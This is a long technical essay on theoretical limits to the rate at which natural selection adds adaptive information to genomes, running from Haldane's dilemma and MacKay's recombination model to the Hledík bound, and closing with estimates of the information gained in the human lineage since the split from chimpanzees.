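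Yudkowsky added a note advising readers not to cite the calculation, but he withdrew only his own mathematics. He still thought that a gain of around one bit per generation fitted the observed pace of evolution, and that the small number of human genes (about 25,000 by the count he used) suggested some limit. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, of which he was the main author, adds that Worden's result must either be wrong or depend on further assumptions. These are reasonable grounds for expecting some limit, but the number of genes can't confirm a rate of one bit per generation, because it doesn't measure how long selection took or how much of the remaining DNA matters.

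### Limited offspring and limited places

Haldane needed a further step to get from the cost of one substitution to a rate of one substitution every 300 generations. He compared the average organism with an ideal one that has every favourable variant now spreading through the population.

*Haldane's Dilemma* (Nelson 2015), an essay defending Haldane, gives an example based on an argument by the biologist George Williams. In the example, favourable variants are spreading at 10,000 genes, each worth 1% in fitness, and the average animal lacks the benefit at 1,000 of them. Its fitness is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, of that of an ideal animal, which has the benefit at all 10,000. If the average animal leaves one offspring, the ideal animal has to leave more than 23,000, which no mammal could do. Nelson concludes that so many substitutions can't happen at once.

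But the ideal animal never exists. If the genes vary independently, the number at which an animal lacks the benefit has a standard deviation of 30. The best animal in a population of a million is about 4.9 standard deviations better than average, so it still lacks the benefit at about 850 genes. It needs only about four times as many offspring as the average animal. Warren Ewens made this objection in 1970, according to *Substitution load revisited* (Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel, 2025). Ewens assumed that each variant was worth 1% and used Haldane's 10% as the most by which the best living animal could exceed the average. He arrived at a substitution about every 20 generations instead of every 300.

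In 1971, Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein each derived a version of the limit that doesn't need an ideal animal, using the number of offspring a species can produce. If each adult has k offspring on which selection can act, and the population has to stay the same size, the shortest average interval between substitutions is −ln p₀ / ln k generations, where p₀ is the favored variant's starting frequency. When k is 1.1, which roughly matches Haldane's 10%, and p₀ is one in 10,000, this gives 97 generations. Haldane's method gives 92 for the same simple case of one gene copy per organism, so this version avoids Ewens's objection and gives nearly the same limit.

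In Kimura's bits, Nei and Felsenstein's limit is log2 k per generation. This is the same as Worden's formula, since N offspring per couple are N/2 per adult. The gain is 0.14 bits when k is 1.1 and one bit when k is 2. Matheson and colleagues point out that women can't easily have more than about 20 children. Even if every couple had 20 and selection accounted for every death, the gain would be only 3.3 bits. Under this accounting, the choice of k can change the answer from about a tenth of a bit to a few bits, but not to hundreds.

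Competition for limited places is the main reason to think Haldane's 10% too low. In a wood with nest sites for 1,000 birds, 5,000 chicks may hatch in a year, and 4,000 will die or fail to breed however good their genes are. If the fitter birds win the sites, selection changes which birds lose out but not how many, and the population stays at 1,000. Biologists call this soft selection. Under hard selection, an organism's genes set its chance of survival regardless of its rivals, so poor genes shrink the population. Frozen Evolution's *Haldane's dilemma applies only to hard selection* takes the position stated in its title. Kimura and Crow discuss a related objection in *Natural selection and gene substitution*. The mathematician William Feller argued that replacing a gene could require far fewer deaths than Haldane calculated, because Haldane had neglected changes in population size.

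Haldane partly anticipated this when he wrote that where food or disease controls numbers, a moderate fall in reproductive capacity makes little difference, and that the loss matters most at the edges of a species' range. Soft selection doesn't remove the limit. In the wood, k is 5, which allows about 2.3 bits per generation if no deaths are due to chance.

Matheson and colleagues made the first estimate of how many deaths are due to selection rather than bad luck. They used records of 517 genetic lines of thale cress, a small weed, grown in eight combinations of location, water supply and planting density. For each line, they counted the deaths beyond those the best line would have suffered in the same conditions. These selective deaths made up between 8.5% and 95% of all deaths, with the highest share in dense, dry plots in Madrid.

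The result makes it hard to defend 10% as a universal maximum. It is weaker evidence about mammals, which produce far fewer offspring than a weed produces seeds. The experiment also lacked some of the hazards that kill wild plants regardless of their genes, and the 517 separate lines probably differ from one another more than neighbours in a wild population do. In their theoretical work, Matheson and colleagues found no general formula for the speed limit when selection acts at more than one stage of life, because a death at one stage can leave room for survivors at another. The death of a mature tree, for example, removes its future seeds but opens a gap where saplings can grow.

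### When one death removes many variants

All these limits rest on adding the separate costs of different variants. Haldane defended this with an example in which three useful variants each occur in one bacterium out of 10,000. By chance, one bacterium in 10^12 has all three, and its descendants could take over. The cost is −ln(10^-12), or 27.6, exactly three times the 9.2 for one variant. Selecting the three together may be faster, but it requires as many deaths as selecting them separately.

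That is right for clones. In sexual populations, recombination gives some offspring unusually many harmful variants and others unusually few. If the offspring with unusually many die, each death removes more harmful variants than an average death would.

This is why Yudkowsky's simulation disagreed with his bound. Suppose offspring carry an average of 10,000 slightly harmful mutations, scattered at random by mating. The number varies between offspring with a standard deviation of about 100, the square root of 10,000. If the half with the most mutations die, the same proportion of deaths as in his bound, the survivors carry about 9,920 on average, or 80 fewer. The population can therefore receive 80 new harmful mutations per offspring in each generation without getting worse. At 10^-8 mutations per letter, that is enough to maintain 8 billion letters, instead of the 100 million in his bound.

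John Maynard Smith had made a similar argument against Haldane in 1968, using a model in which the least fit half of the population dies each generation. Matheson and colleagues note that he also assumed the survivors could always produce enough offspring to replace the dead. So it is unclear how much of the speed of selection in his model came from removing the least fit half and how much came from the unlimited supply of offspring.

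Luck plays a large part in which animals predators and diseases kill, so they don't reliably remove the half with the most harmful mutations. The benefit shrinks in proportion. If the correlation between an animal's place in the survival ranking and its number of mutations is only 0.1, the population can absorb 8 new mutations per offspring instead of 80, still about ten times what one death per mutation allows. At a correlation of 0.01, the advantage disappears. Competition for nest sites or mates should make the ranking matter more, since an animal with slightly worse genes than its rivals can end up with no nest site or mate at all, but none of these calculations shows how strong the correlation is in wild mammals.

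The same process can speed up the spread of favourable variants. Sexual populations gain far more than one bit per generation in a model that the physicist David MacKay based on this process, but Worden has rejected the model's assumptions as unrealistic.

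## How recombination and weak selection raise the limit

David MacKay described his model in a 1999 preprint and in "Why have sex?", a chapter of his 2003 textbook on information theory. He found that a population of clones gains at most about one bit per generation, much as the older limits imply, while a sexual population with G sites in its genome can gain on the order of √G, or thousands of bits per generation for a genome of 10^8 sites. Later work has confirmed that recombination can let a population far exceed the older limits, though no real species meets all the conditions of MacKay's model.

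### MacKay's model

Each site in the genome is either good or bad, and an animal's fitness is simply its number of good sites. The population doubles in each generation, and then the less fit half dies before breeding. At the start, every site in every animal is good or bad at random. The gain follows in four steps:

1. The number of good sites in a random genome averages G/2, with a standard deviation of √G/2, like the number of heads in G coin tosses.
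2. The better half of a normal distribution averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean.
3. The survivors therefore have about 0.4√G more good sites than the average animal born in their generation.
4. Their children take a random half of their sites from each parent. This keeps the average where it was and restores nearly all of the spread, so the next generation can gain about as much again.

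When G is 10^8, the standard deviation is 5,000 sites and the gain is about 4,000 sites per generation. The standard deviation shrinks as good sites become more common, so the gain has fallen to 2,400 per generation by the time 90% of sites are good. Making almost every site good takes about 2√G generations, or 20,000.

The fourth step fails in a population of clones, because each child is a copy of a single parent. In a population of 10,000, about 13 rounds of halving leave only the descendants of the best original genome, and after that only new mutations create differences.

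Raising the mutation rate doesn't help much. Suppose each child has m new mutations and a fraction f of sites are already good. When f is above one half, a random mutation is more likely to spoil a good site than to repair a bad one, so the children average (2f − 1)m fewer good sites than their parents. The mutations also make the children vary more in how many good sites they have. Keeping the better half recovers about √m good sites, partly because of variation left over from earlier generations. The net gain per generation is √m − (2f − 1)m. When three-quarters of sites are good, this gain is largest at one mutation per child, where it is half a site. With ten mutations per child, the population would lose nearly two good sites per generation.

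MacKay counted each extra good site as one bit. *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* (2008), by the computer scientist Chris Watkins, gives a formula for converting that count into adaptive information. If selection has raised the probability that each site is good from 1/2 to p, a genome of G independent sites holds about 2.9 × G × (p − 1/2)² bits of adaptive information, as long as p is still close to 1/2.

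In the first generation, selection raises p from 0.5 to 0.50004, which gives only 0.46 bits in total. That shift adds 4,000 good sites, less than the 5,000 by which random genomes typically differ from the average, so a genome with that many extra is not unusual. But the information grows with the square of the shift in p. After 1,000 generations it is about 460,000 bits, and after 20,000 it is close to the full 10^8, an average of 5,000 bits per generation. MacKay's figure is therefore about right for a long run of steady selection, but not for a single generation.

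Several of the model's assumptions make the gain larger than a real species could expect:

- *Exact ranking.* The less fit half always dies. If luck lowers the correlation between survival rank and number of good sites to 0.1, the gain falls from 4,000 sites per generation to 400.
- *Free shuffling.* Real chromosomes pass to offspring in long pieces, so a good variant can stay attached to a bad neighbour for many generations.
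- *Variation at the start.* Half of all copies of every site begin as good. In real populations most positions in the genome hardly vary. Two human genomes, for example, differ at roughly one letter in 1,000. With that much variation, the standard deviation would be about 220 sites instead of 5,000, and the gain about 180 per generation. Selection would then use up the variation, and further gains would have to wait for mutation.
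- *Little drift.* With 10^8 sites, each good site raises fitness by only about 0.016%. Drift overrides so small an advantage unless the population is well above 6,000.

The shortage of variation seems the most serious of these for a long run of evolution, because mutation has to supply every new variant, and drift soon eliminates most of them.

### Worden's reply

In most of his 2022 postscript, Worden disputes another assumption behind MacKay's result, that fitness is a sum. A protein works only if it folds correctly, and folding depends on its sequence in a complicated way, so correcting the letters one at a time in any order would not steadily improve the protein. The Krebs cycle, a series of reactions by which cells obtain energy, needs every one of its enzymes. An eye or a brain needs the right cells to connect to each other. Worden concludes that fitness is at least as demanding as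 a product, which is zero if any factor is zero, and that MacKay's result is irrelevant to any living species.

MacKay's result changes little if the only change is that the sites' effects on fitness multiply instead of adding. Selection in his model depends only on the animals' ranking, and ranking them by a product gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the factors' logarithms. For example, if each bad site makes some enzyme 0.1% less effective, the model works almost as before. Worden reports that MacKay found the same rapid gain when fitness depended on products of pairs of sites.

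Cases are harder when the effect of one site depends on many others, which geneticists call *epistasis*. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, examine the extreme case using a standard model of a population that accumulates one beneficial mutation after another. Without epistasis, the population eventually reaches the best possible genome by changing about three-quarters of the letters in a random starting sequence. If every letter's effect depends on all the others, the population soon stops at a genome that no single change can improve. For a genome of five million letters, this takes only about 17 substitutions.

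Real genomes lie between these extremes. Hledík and colleagues point out that many traits depend on large numbers of variants with small effects, according to studies comparing many individuals' genomes. MacKay's assumption is reasonable for adjusting such traits, including body size, but it poorly describes how a population finds a new protein. His model is therefore a better guide to how quickly selection can tune an existing design than to how quickly it can produce a new one.

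Worden also objects that MacKay never defined the information he was counting, since only an observer who already knew which sites were good could count it. That objection is fair to MacKay's count, but it doesn't apply to adaptive information, which can be defined without labeling the good sites.

Worden illustrates how slow evolution must be with an imagined fish that evolves a detector of electric fields. The organ needs 40 bits of design information and raises fitness by 20%. Forty correct choices would almost never occur together by chance, so he divides the organ's evolution into ten stages of four bits, each worth 2% in fitness. One fish in 16 has the right traits for a stage by chance, and those fish need about 130 generations to become half the population. Ten stages take 1,300 generations, an average of 0.03 bits per generation, without counting the time for useful variants to arise.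 Worden can't see how recombination would help these variants spread faster, but he thinks MacKay's model would let the whole organ evolve within one generation.

Recombination can raise the total gain without making any variant spread faster. In MacKay's model, each site takes thousands of generations to go from half good to nearly all good, but the total gain is large because millions of sites change together. Worden's example covers only one organ and leaves out everything else that selection is changing. If 1,000 independent traits were at similar stages at the same time, the species would gain 30 bits per generation. Each trait's 2% advantage adds at most 0.0001 to the relative fitness variance, so all 1,000 would add at most 0.1, which a species could plausibly sustain.

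Yudkowsky's simulation in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* doesn't settle the dispute. It uses random recombination and exact selection of the fitter half, as MacKay's model does, so it can't show whether wild animals satisfy those assumptions.

### A bound for any pattern of fitness

Hledík and colleagues proved a limit that doesn't require additive fitness, free shuffling or any particular starting variation. It applies to the standard mathematical models of finite populations, with any pattern of mutation and recombination:

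gain per generation ≤ k × N × C

- The *gain* is the increase in adaptive information at the level of the whole population, which covers how common every genome is.
- *N* is the population size or, for a real species, the effective population size.
- *k* is the number of parents that selection picks for each offspring. It is 1 for clones and 2 if selection acts on the choice of both parents.
- *C* is the cost of selection, in bits. If x is a genotype's share of the population and w is its fitness relative to the average, C is the sum of x × w × log2(w) over all genotypes.

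When selection is weak, C is close to V/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72V, where V is the variance in relative fitness. If half the mice in a population have 0.5 times the average fitness and the other half have 1.5 times, V is 0.25 and C is 0.19, while the approximation gives 0.18. With 1,000 such mice and selection acting on both parents, the bound is about 380 bits per generation.

The proof treats reproduction as a series of draws. Without selection, a genotype that makes up 10% of the population provides 10% of the parents on average. Selection changes those odds, and C measures how much it changes them in a single draw. Producing N offspring takes kN draws, so selection can contribute at most kNC bits to the next generation. Some of that influence may not last, so kNC is an upper bound on the information the population gains per generation.

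The same total limits the information in individual genomes, which can't exceed the information in the population's overall make-up. The information in traits can't exceed the information in genomes, so the bound also covers traits, which were Worden's main concern.

MacKay's model stays within the bound. When the better half survives, the survivors have a relative fitness of 2 and the rest 0, so C is one bit. This selection acts once on each child rather than separately on its parents, so k is effectively 1 and a population of 10,000 can gain at most 10,000 bits per generation. Even if drift is ignored, the gain in adaptive information with 10^8 sites peaks at about 7,600 bits.

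The factor of N helps less when the limit is measured against computation. A generation of 10,000 animals has 10,000 brains, so the bound per animal is only kC, or about two bits if C is one and k is two. Hledík and colleagues make a similar observation about artificial selection and genetic algorithms. A larger population takes more work in those cases, because a breeder has to raise every animal and a programmer has to test every candidate, and the maximum gain rises in proportion to that work.

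### Why weak selection gains more per unit of cost

One new variant in a population of 1,000 clones shows where the factor of N comes from. If the variant has no effect on fitness, it has a one in 1,000 chance of eventually taking over.

Suppose first that selection is as strong as possible, and only the carrier reproduces. The variant takes over in one generation. Its chance of winning rises from one in 1,000 to certainty, a gain of log2(1,000), or about 10 bits. The carrier's relative fitness is 1,000 and its share of the population is 1/1,000, so C is also about 10 bits. The gain is therefore one bit per unit of C, although the bound allows 1,000. All 1,000 offspring have the same parent, so the first draw already determines which variant wins. The other 999 draws use up selection without adding information about the outcome.

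If the variant instead raises fitness by only 0.01%, its chance of taking over rises from 0.1% to about 0.11%, a gain of around 7.5 millionths of a bit. The cost of selection, summed over all generations until the variant takes over or disappears, is around 7.5 billionths of a bit. That is about 1,000 bits per unit of cost, the most that the bound allows in a population of this size. Drift causes most of the change in the variant's frequency, and selection only makes the variant slightly more likely to take over.

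A few millionths of a bit is useless by itself, so weak selection gains a lot of information only if it acts on very many variants. Recombination lets their small effects add up.

The older limits were so much lower because Haldane, Kimura and Worden all analysed selection as a predictable process in which the favoured variant is sure to win, which is the least efficient case. Hledík (2024), in *Genetic information and biological optimization*, finds that Worden's original limit holds if genotype frequencies change predictably and there is no recombination. Worden also claimed that it holds for finite populations, but Hledík shows that this was a mistake, because Worden's measure rises whenever a population becomes more uniform, and drift makes populations more uniform even without selection.

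Charles R-W's 2026 post on the blog Fruit of Preterition explains the role of population size by treating selection as a message that a population receives through the noise of genetic drift. If drift is approximated by a bell curve of fixed width, the population can receive at most ½ ln(1 + Nₑ × Var(ln w)) nats per generation for a single variant, where Nₑ is the effective population size, Var(ln w) is the variance of the logarithm of fitness, and a nat is about 1.44 bits. With an effective size of 10,000 and a variance of 0.25, the limit is only 5.6 bits per generation.

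Hledík and colleagues' bound for the same numbers is about 1,800 bits when k is 1. Most of the difference comes from having just one variant. Splitting the same variance equally among 100 independent variants and applying the formula to each gives a total of about 235 bits. With 10,000 variants the total is about 1,600 bits, and as the number of variants grows it approaches Nₑ × V/(2 ln 2), which is Hledík and colleagues' bound for weak selection. The blog post's conclusion that selection can act on only a small fraction of variable sites at once doesn't carry over to sexual species, because R-W leaves sex out of the model, and recombination makes it reasonable to add up many variants as if they were independent.

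### Why real gains fall short of the bound

kNC is a theoretical ceiling, not a rate measured in a population, and there are several reasons to expect real species to stay well below it. Strong selection wastes most of its influence, as in the example of the single carrier. Selection that changes direction, favouring thick fur in one century and thin fur in the next, uses up some of the population's capacity for selection both times and may produce no gain at all.

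Even steady, weak selection can reach the ceiling only briefly. Hledík works out that, to reach it, selection must oppose all the other evolutionary forces combined and be exactly twice as strong as they are. This condition isn't met when a population has just started to adapt, because mutation and drift are not yet pulling it back, or when it has finished adapting, because the opposing forces are then as strong as selection. By that stage, selection still places a burden on the population, but the information has stopped increasing.

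### The cost of keeping information

Selection is still needed at that stage because mutation keeps damaging what earlier selection achieved. Hledík and colleagues have no general bound on how much selection is needed to maintain those gains, but they calculate the amount for a single site with two variants.

Strong selection removes each harmful mutation almost as soon as it appears. The cost of selection needed to maintain one bit at the site is then μ/ln 2 per generation, where μ is the mutation rate, so one unit of cost maintains about 0.69/μ bits. At a rate of 10^-8 this is about 70 million bits, similar to the older limits on how much information a genome can hold.

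When selection is weak, both variants drift, and selection only makes the good one somewhat more common over time. The information maintained and the cost are both proportional to the square of the fitness advantage, so their ratio doesn't depend on the size of the advantage. One unit of cost maintains about N/μ bits if N × μ is small. For a population of 10,000 with the same mutation rate, this is 10^12 bits, far more than any mammal's genome could store. Hledík and colleagues conclude that something else must limit how much information real genomes hold, such as their length, epistasis, physical links between sites, or the share of sites under strong selection.

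One test of the calculation simulated a population of 40 individuals, each with 1,000 sites. Each good site multiplied fitness by 1.01, and parents' sites shuffled freely. The individuals began with about 500 good sites each, and the number rose until mutation and drift balanced selection, at an implied average of about 670. A genome that good would be extraordinarily rare by chance alone. The population held 88 bits of information, or 0.088 bits per site, which took only 0.0012 bits of selection per generation. At the efficiency of strong selection, holding 88 bits would have taken about 50 times as much.

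The simulation also counters two of Worden's criticisms of MacKay. Its fitness function was multiplicative, so weak selection on many sites doesn't need additive fitness to work. Worden had also argued that if fitness depends only on the number of good sites, G sites can specify no more than about log2(G) bits about the animal's traits. That limit would be 10 bits for this population, but the simulation measured 88 bits. The number of possible values doesn't limit adaptive information, because selection can hold a trait at a value that would almost never occur by chance.

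In further runs with 10,000 sites, the advantage of recombination depended on weak selection. When the cost of selection reached about 0.1 bits per generation or more, the frequency of good variants depended increasingly on which other variants they happened to occur with. Extremely strong selection maintained less information than moderate selection. Without recombination, the population maintained less information at every cost.

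### How much a breeder could write into a genome

Watkins had found a similar advantage for sexual populations in 2008, using a thought experiment about an imprisoned geneticist. Alice can communicate with her colleague Bob only by breeding fruit flies in her cell. After many generations she releases the flies, and Bob catches one and reads its genome. The amount that Alice can tell him measures how much information selection can put into a genome. Bob may catch only one fly because each animal needs all the instructions for building its body, so a message spread across the population wouldn't count.

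In Watkins's calculation, the better-matching half of the flies breeds in each generation. A short genome that selection keeps free of errors can hold about 0.7/u bits, where u is the mutation rate per site. Longer genomes don't help clones much, because even the strongest possible selection maintains only on the order of ln(N)/u bits in a population of N clones. With recombination and a long enough genome, the limit is about 0.11/u² bits. If u is 0.001, the short genome holds about 700 bits, a population of 500 clones holds roughly 6,000, and a large sexual population holds about 115,000. Watkins's simulations of 500 genomes also showed a large gap between sexual and clonal populations at low mutation rates. Two-parent reproduction did somewhat worse than the calculation, which assumes that every parent can contribute to every child.

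Wei Dai's version of Yudkowsky's program showed the same inverse-square relationship, so the result was probably not due to a bug. But the relationship holds only if the population is larger than about 1/(4u). At a mutation rate of 10^-8, that means 25 million breeding individuals, far above the effective population size of most large mammals. For smaller populations, Watkins's equations give a limit of roughly 0.46N/u bits. This limit is proportional to 1/u, like Yudkowsky's original one, but is thousands of times higher for a population of 10,000.

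To reach these limits, a population has to spread its information thinly over a very long genome, so that most sites are only slightly more likely to be good than bad. Watkins describes this as a distributed genetic code in a later set of slides, *Precision of adaptation*. It would suit a trait such as brain size, which can depend on thousands of variants without needing any particular one, but not the working part of an enzyme, where one wrong letter can stop the reaction. Protecting letters like that requires strong selection, which is much less efficient per bit.

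Watkins thought it plausible that nature uses distributed codes, perhaps in stretches of DNA that look like junk. If so, biologists can't measure adaptive information by counting the sites that selection visibly protects and allowing two bits for each, because they would miss sites where selection is too weak to detect. The count can also be far too high. In Peck and Waxman's extreme case of epistasis, selection protects all five million letters, which would suggest 10 million bits, even though selection had put only about 17 of those letters in place.

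## An information budget for the human lineage

Despite these problems, counting the DNA letters that selection protects is the best way to start estimating how much adaptive information the human genome holds. The total can't exceed the genome's storage capacity of 6×10^9 bits, the figure behind Cotra's separate genome anchor. It must be much smaller, because most of the 3×10^9 letters seem free to change without harm.

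### How much of the genome selection protects

Geneticists call a stretch of DNA *constrained* if selection removes many of the mutations in it. To estimate the constrained share of the genome, they line up matching DNA from many species and look for positions that differ less often than they would without selection. They usually estimate that expected rate from ancestral repeats, the remains of sequences that once copied themselves around the genome and now mostly do nothing.

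Suppose that 10% of the letters in these repeats show very few differences between species by chance, while 19% of letters in the whole genome show very few. If all constrained letters show very few differences, the excess would be explained by 10% of the genome being constrained, because that 10% plus a tenth of the remaining 90% makes 19%. The comparison estimates how many letters are constrained, but it can't distinguish them from letters that stayed similar by chance.

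Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues (2023) made this kind of comparison across 240 species in *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*. They estimate that at least 332 million letters of the human genome, or 10.7%, are constrained. They could individually identify only 101 million of these, or 3.3% of the genome, while keeping false positives to about one in 20.

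Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, notes that this total is about a third higher than an earlier estimate of 253 million letters. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014) made that estimate in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* by looking at inserted and deleted letters instead of changed ones. Ponting also points out that the newer method didn't allow for differences in mutation rate between large regions of the genome, so a region where mutations are rare can look constrained even if no selection acts on it.

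Comparisons between distant species can also miss DNA that became useful recently. Kuderna, Ulirsch and colleagues (2023) compared only primates in *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* and found 157 million letters in constrained stretches, or 5.1% of the genome. Constraint is harder to detect among primates because they have had only about 65 million years to diverge, so many letters are unchanged just because there has been little time for mutations.

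Another approach looks for selection within our own species, where harmful variants tend to stay rare. *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* (Di, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses this pattern to estimate that roughly 8 or 9% of mutations outside protein-coding DNA are harmful, most of them only slightly. The 5% of sites that vary least across primates account for only about 17% of these harmful mutations, so the two approaches give similar percentages but partly identify different DNA.

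At two bits per letter, 332 million letters hold 6.6×10^8 bits, and the 101 million that Christmas and colleagues could identify hold 2×10^8 bits. A round working figure is 6×10^8 bits, or 75 megabytes.

That is probably too high for the constrained letters, because selection rarely requires one exact letter. Many changes to the third letter of a codon (the three-letter unit that specifies an amino acid) don't change the protein. Christmas and colleagues found constraint at 74% of coding positions where any change alters the protein, but at only 18.5% of those where no change does.

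A letter under weak selection also holds much less than two bits. Di and colleagues count a mutation as harmful if it lowers fitness by more than 0.001%. For a site with two variants and a fitness difference of that size, the weak-selection formula of Hledík and colleagues gives only about 0.007 bits at an effective population size of 10,000. But the estimate leaves out any information spread thinly over DNA with no detectable constraint. Nobody has measured that amount, so 6×10^8 bits is a reasonable working figure but not a firm upper limit.

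Most of this information is far older than our species. It includes instructions for copying DNA, digesting food and building a liver, and chimpanzees have nearly all of it too.

### The gain since the split from chimpanzees

The recount of our lineage's computation assumed a split from chimpanzees about 7.5 million years ago, which is 300,000 generations at 25 years each. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* gives a more recent date of 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago, or about 190,000 to 250,000 generations at 25 to 29 years each. The difference is too small to matter here.

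At one bit per generation, selection has added 3×10^5 bits since the split, or about 37 kilobytes. Hledík and colleagues' bound allows far more. With an effective population size of 10^4, a relative fitness variance (V) of 0.01 and selection on both parents, the calculation is:

1. The cost of selection is 0.01 / (2 ln 2), or 0.0072 bits.
2. Multiplying by two parents and 10^4 individuals gives 144 bits per generation.
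3. Over 3×10^5 generations, the ceiling is 4×10^7 bits, or about 5 megabytes.

These inputs are illustrative. A variance V of 0.01 means that people's expected numbers of surviving children typically differ from the average by about 10%. We can't read V directly from family records, because actual family sizes also vary by luck. If every couple could expect two surviving children and family sizes differed only by chance, the relative variance in family size would still be about 0.5, but V would be zero.

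Only the part of V that produces new adaptation belongs in this calculation. Fruit of Preterition argues that most selection goes into removing harmful mutations, which preserves information without adding any.

| Effective population size | V available for new adaptation | Ceiling per generation | Ceiling since the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 0.001 | 14 bits | 4×10^6 bits |
| 10^4 | 0.01 | 144 bits | 4×10^7 bits |
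| 10^4 | 0.1 | 1,400 bits | 4×10^8 bits |
| 10^5 | 0.01 | 1,400 bits | 4×10^8 bits |

Hledík and colleagues give a similar example. With an effective population size of 10^4 and a cost of 0.03 bits, a species could in theory gain 6×10^8 bits in a million generations, as much as the working figure for the whole human genome. They think this is unlikely to have happened, since some of the selection was probably strong or changed direction.

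Mutations arise slowly, which is another reason to doubt that our ancestors came close to the ceiling. In Hledík and colleagues' model of a single site that starts unadapted, information builds up over roughly 1/μ generations, where μ is the mutation rate. At a rate of 10^-8 per letter, that is 100 million generations, more than 300 times as many as our lineage has had since it split off. Variants already present at the split could have sped up gains at some sites, but they covered only a small part of the genome.

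### How many of the differences came from selection

Luo, Mangan and colleagues (2026) report in *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes* that humans and chimpanzees differ by tens of millions of mutations, and they expect only a small fraction to matter much for human traits. The ceiling for an effective population size of 10^4 and a V of 0.01 is 4×10^7 bits. If the total is 40 million mutations and half occurred in the human lineage, selection would have had to determine every one of those 20 million letters, at two bits each, to reach that ceiling. The larger ceilings in the table would require ten times as many letters.

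Mutation and drift could have produced differences on this scale without selection. Each new copy of the genome has about 30 mutations, at a rate of 10^-8 per letter. Mutations with no effect on fitness take over a population at the same rate as they arise in one genome copy, whatever the population size, because a larger population produces more of them but each has a proportionally smaller chance of doing so. Over 3×10^5 generations, this gives about 9 million substitutions in the human lineage.

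Many of the other differences are older than the split. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* estimates the effective size of the ancestral population at about 198,000. In a population that large, two copies of a gene typically trace back to a common ancestor about 400,000 generations earlier, which adds roughly 12 million differences to each lineage. This brings the total for both lineages to about 42 million, so the number of differences by itself is not evidence of selection.

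A better test compares genetic changes that alter an amino acid with silent changes, which leave the protein the same. *Uncovering adaptive evolution in the human lineage* describes how researchers compare the ratio of the two between species with the ratio within one species. Suppose that there are 40 protein-altering variants for every 100 silent ones within a species, but 46 protein-altering differences for every 100 silent ones between species. Mutation and drift explain 40 of the 46, and the other six, or 13%, are probably due to positive selection, which favours new variants.

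Estimates for our lineage are about that low. *Evidence for Pervasive Adaptive Protein Evolution in Wild Mice* (Halligan, Oliver and colleagues, 2010) reports that recent estimates of the adaptive share were at most 13% in hominids and at least 50% in fruit flies. *Natural Selection and Genetic Diversity in the Butterfly Heliconius melpomene* cites estimates of 13% for humans and 57% for a fruit fly, from a method that gives less weight to rare variants. Many rare variants are slightly harmful and will never spread, so counting them in full makes adaptation look rarer than it was.

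If our lineage averaged one amino acid change per gene, it had about 20,000 changes, and the 13% that were adaptive come to 2,600. At two bits each, that is roughly 5,000 bits. Haldane's rate of one substitution every 300 generations would have allowed only 1,000 adaptive substitutions in the whole genome since the split, fewer than this estimate for proteins alone.

Because 80% of the individually identified constrained letters are outside protein-coding DNA, the budget has to cover more than proteins. We can make a generous estimate for the whole genome by assuming that a tenth of the 20 million changes in the human lineage fell in constrained DNA, and that 13% of those were adaptive. That makes 260,000 adaptive changes, or about 5×10^5 bits. The true number of changes in constrained DNA must be lower, because constraint slows change. The 13% figure also comes only from proteins. Still,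 the result is much closer to one bit per generation than to the theoretical ceiling.

A count of changed letters also leaves out large rearrangements. According to *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome can't be matched letter for letter with another's, partly because repetitive DNA is hard to align. Some of the best candidates for changes that affected the human brain are duplicated genes, including SRGAP2C and members of the NOTCH2NL family, which researchers have linked to the evolution of the frontal cortex. Crediting selection with two bits for every letter in a new copy would overstate its contribution, because a single mutation can duplicate thousands of letters, and most of them would have stayed the same for the few million years since even without selection.

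Other candidates are in DNA that controls when genes are active. Luo and colleagues compared 20 complete ape and human genome sequences and found 1,596 regions that changed unusually fast on the human side, with at least 29 changes per 500 letters. Laboratory tests showed that some of these regions can switch on genes in the developing brain. The regions cover 1.7 million letters, so at that density they contain about 100,000 changes, or 2×10^5 bits if selection chose every one. But the regions also mutate unusually fast, which explains some of the changes, so selection must have added fewer bits than that. Some of the bits it did add will have affected other organs, such as the heart.

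### Information that a count of substitutions misses

Selection can add information to a genome without completing any substitutions. Suppose 10,000 sites affect some trait, and each is equally likely to have its good or bad variant. Genomes then have 5,000 good variants on average, with a standard deviation of 50. If selection raises the chance of the good variant at every site from 50% to 55%, the average rises to 5,500.

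Each site now holds only about 0.007 bits, but together the sites hold 72 bits, even though no substitutions have occurred. The new average is ten standard deviations above the old one, and chance alone would produce a genome as good as the new average about once in 10^23 tries.

In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) looked for shifts of this kind in DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, spanning 18,000 years. For each variant, they tested whether its frequency moved steadily in one direction by more than migration, mixing and drift would explain. They found strong evidence of selection at 479 places in the genome and project that there are at least 3,800. They attribute only about 2% of all the change in variant frequencies to selection in a consistent direction.

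These shifts can be roughly converted into bits. The typical variant among the 479 has a selection coefficient of 0.86%, and the less common version now has a frequency of about 13%. If selection had made such a variant steadily more common for 10,000 years, under their model it would have started at about 3%. A rise from 3% to 13% adds about 0.13 bits to a genome drawn at random, so 479 rises of that size would add about 60 bits. If all 3,800 projected cases were as strong, they would add nearly 500 bits.

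The 10,000 years span about 345 generations, so the gain is between 0.2 and 1.4 bits per generation. The upper figure is probably too high for the cases it includes, since the weaker signals should involve smaller shifts. But both figures leave out variants under selection that is too weak to detect individually.

Akbari and colleagues found signs of such selection by adding up the effects of many variants that predict the same trait today. Predicted schizophrenia risk fell by about three-quarters of a standard deviation over 10,000 years, and the signal disappeared only after they removed 825 places in the genome from the analysis. Variants that now predict higher scores on intelligence tests became more common, but they caution that such scores mean nothing in the preliterate societies where most of the selection occurred. They found no trend in variants that predict brain volume.

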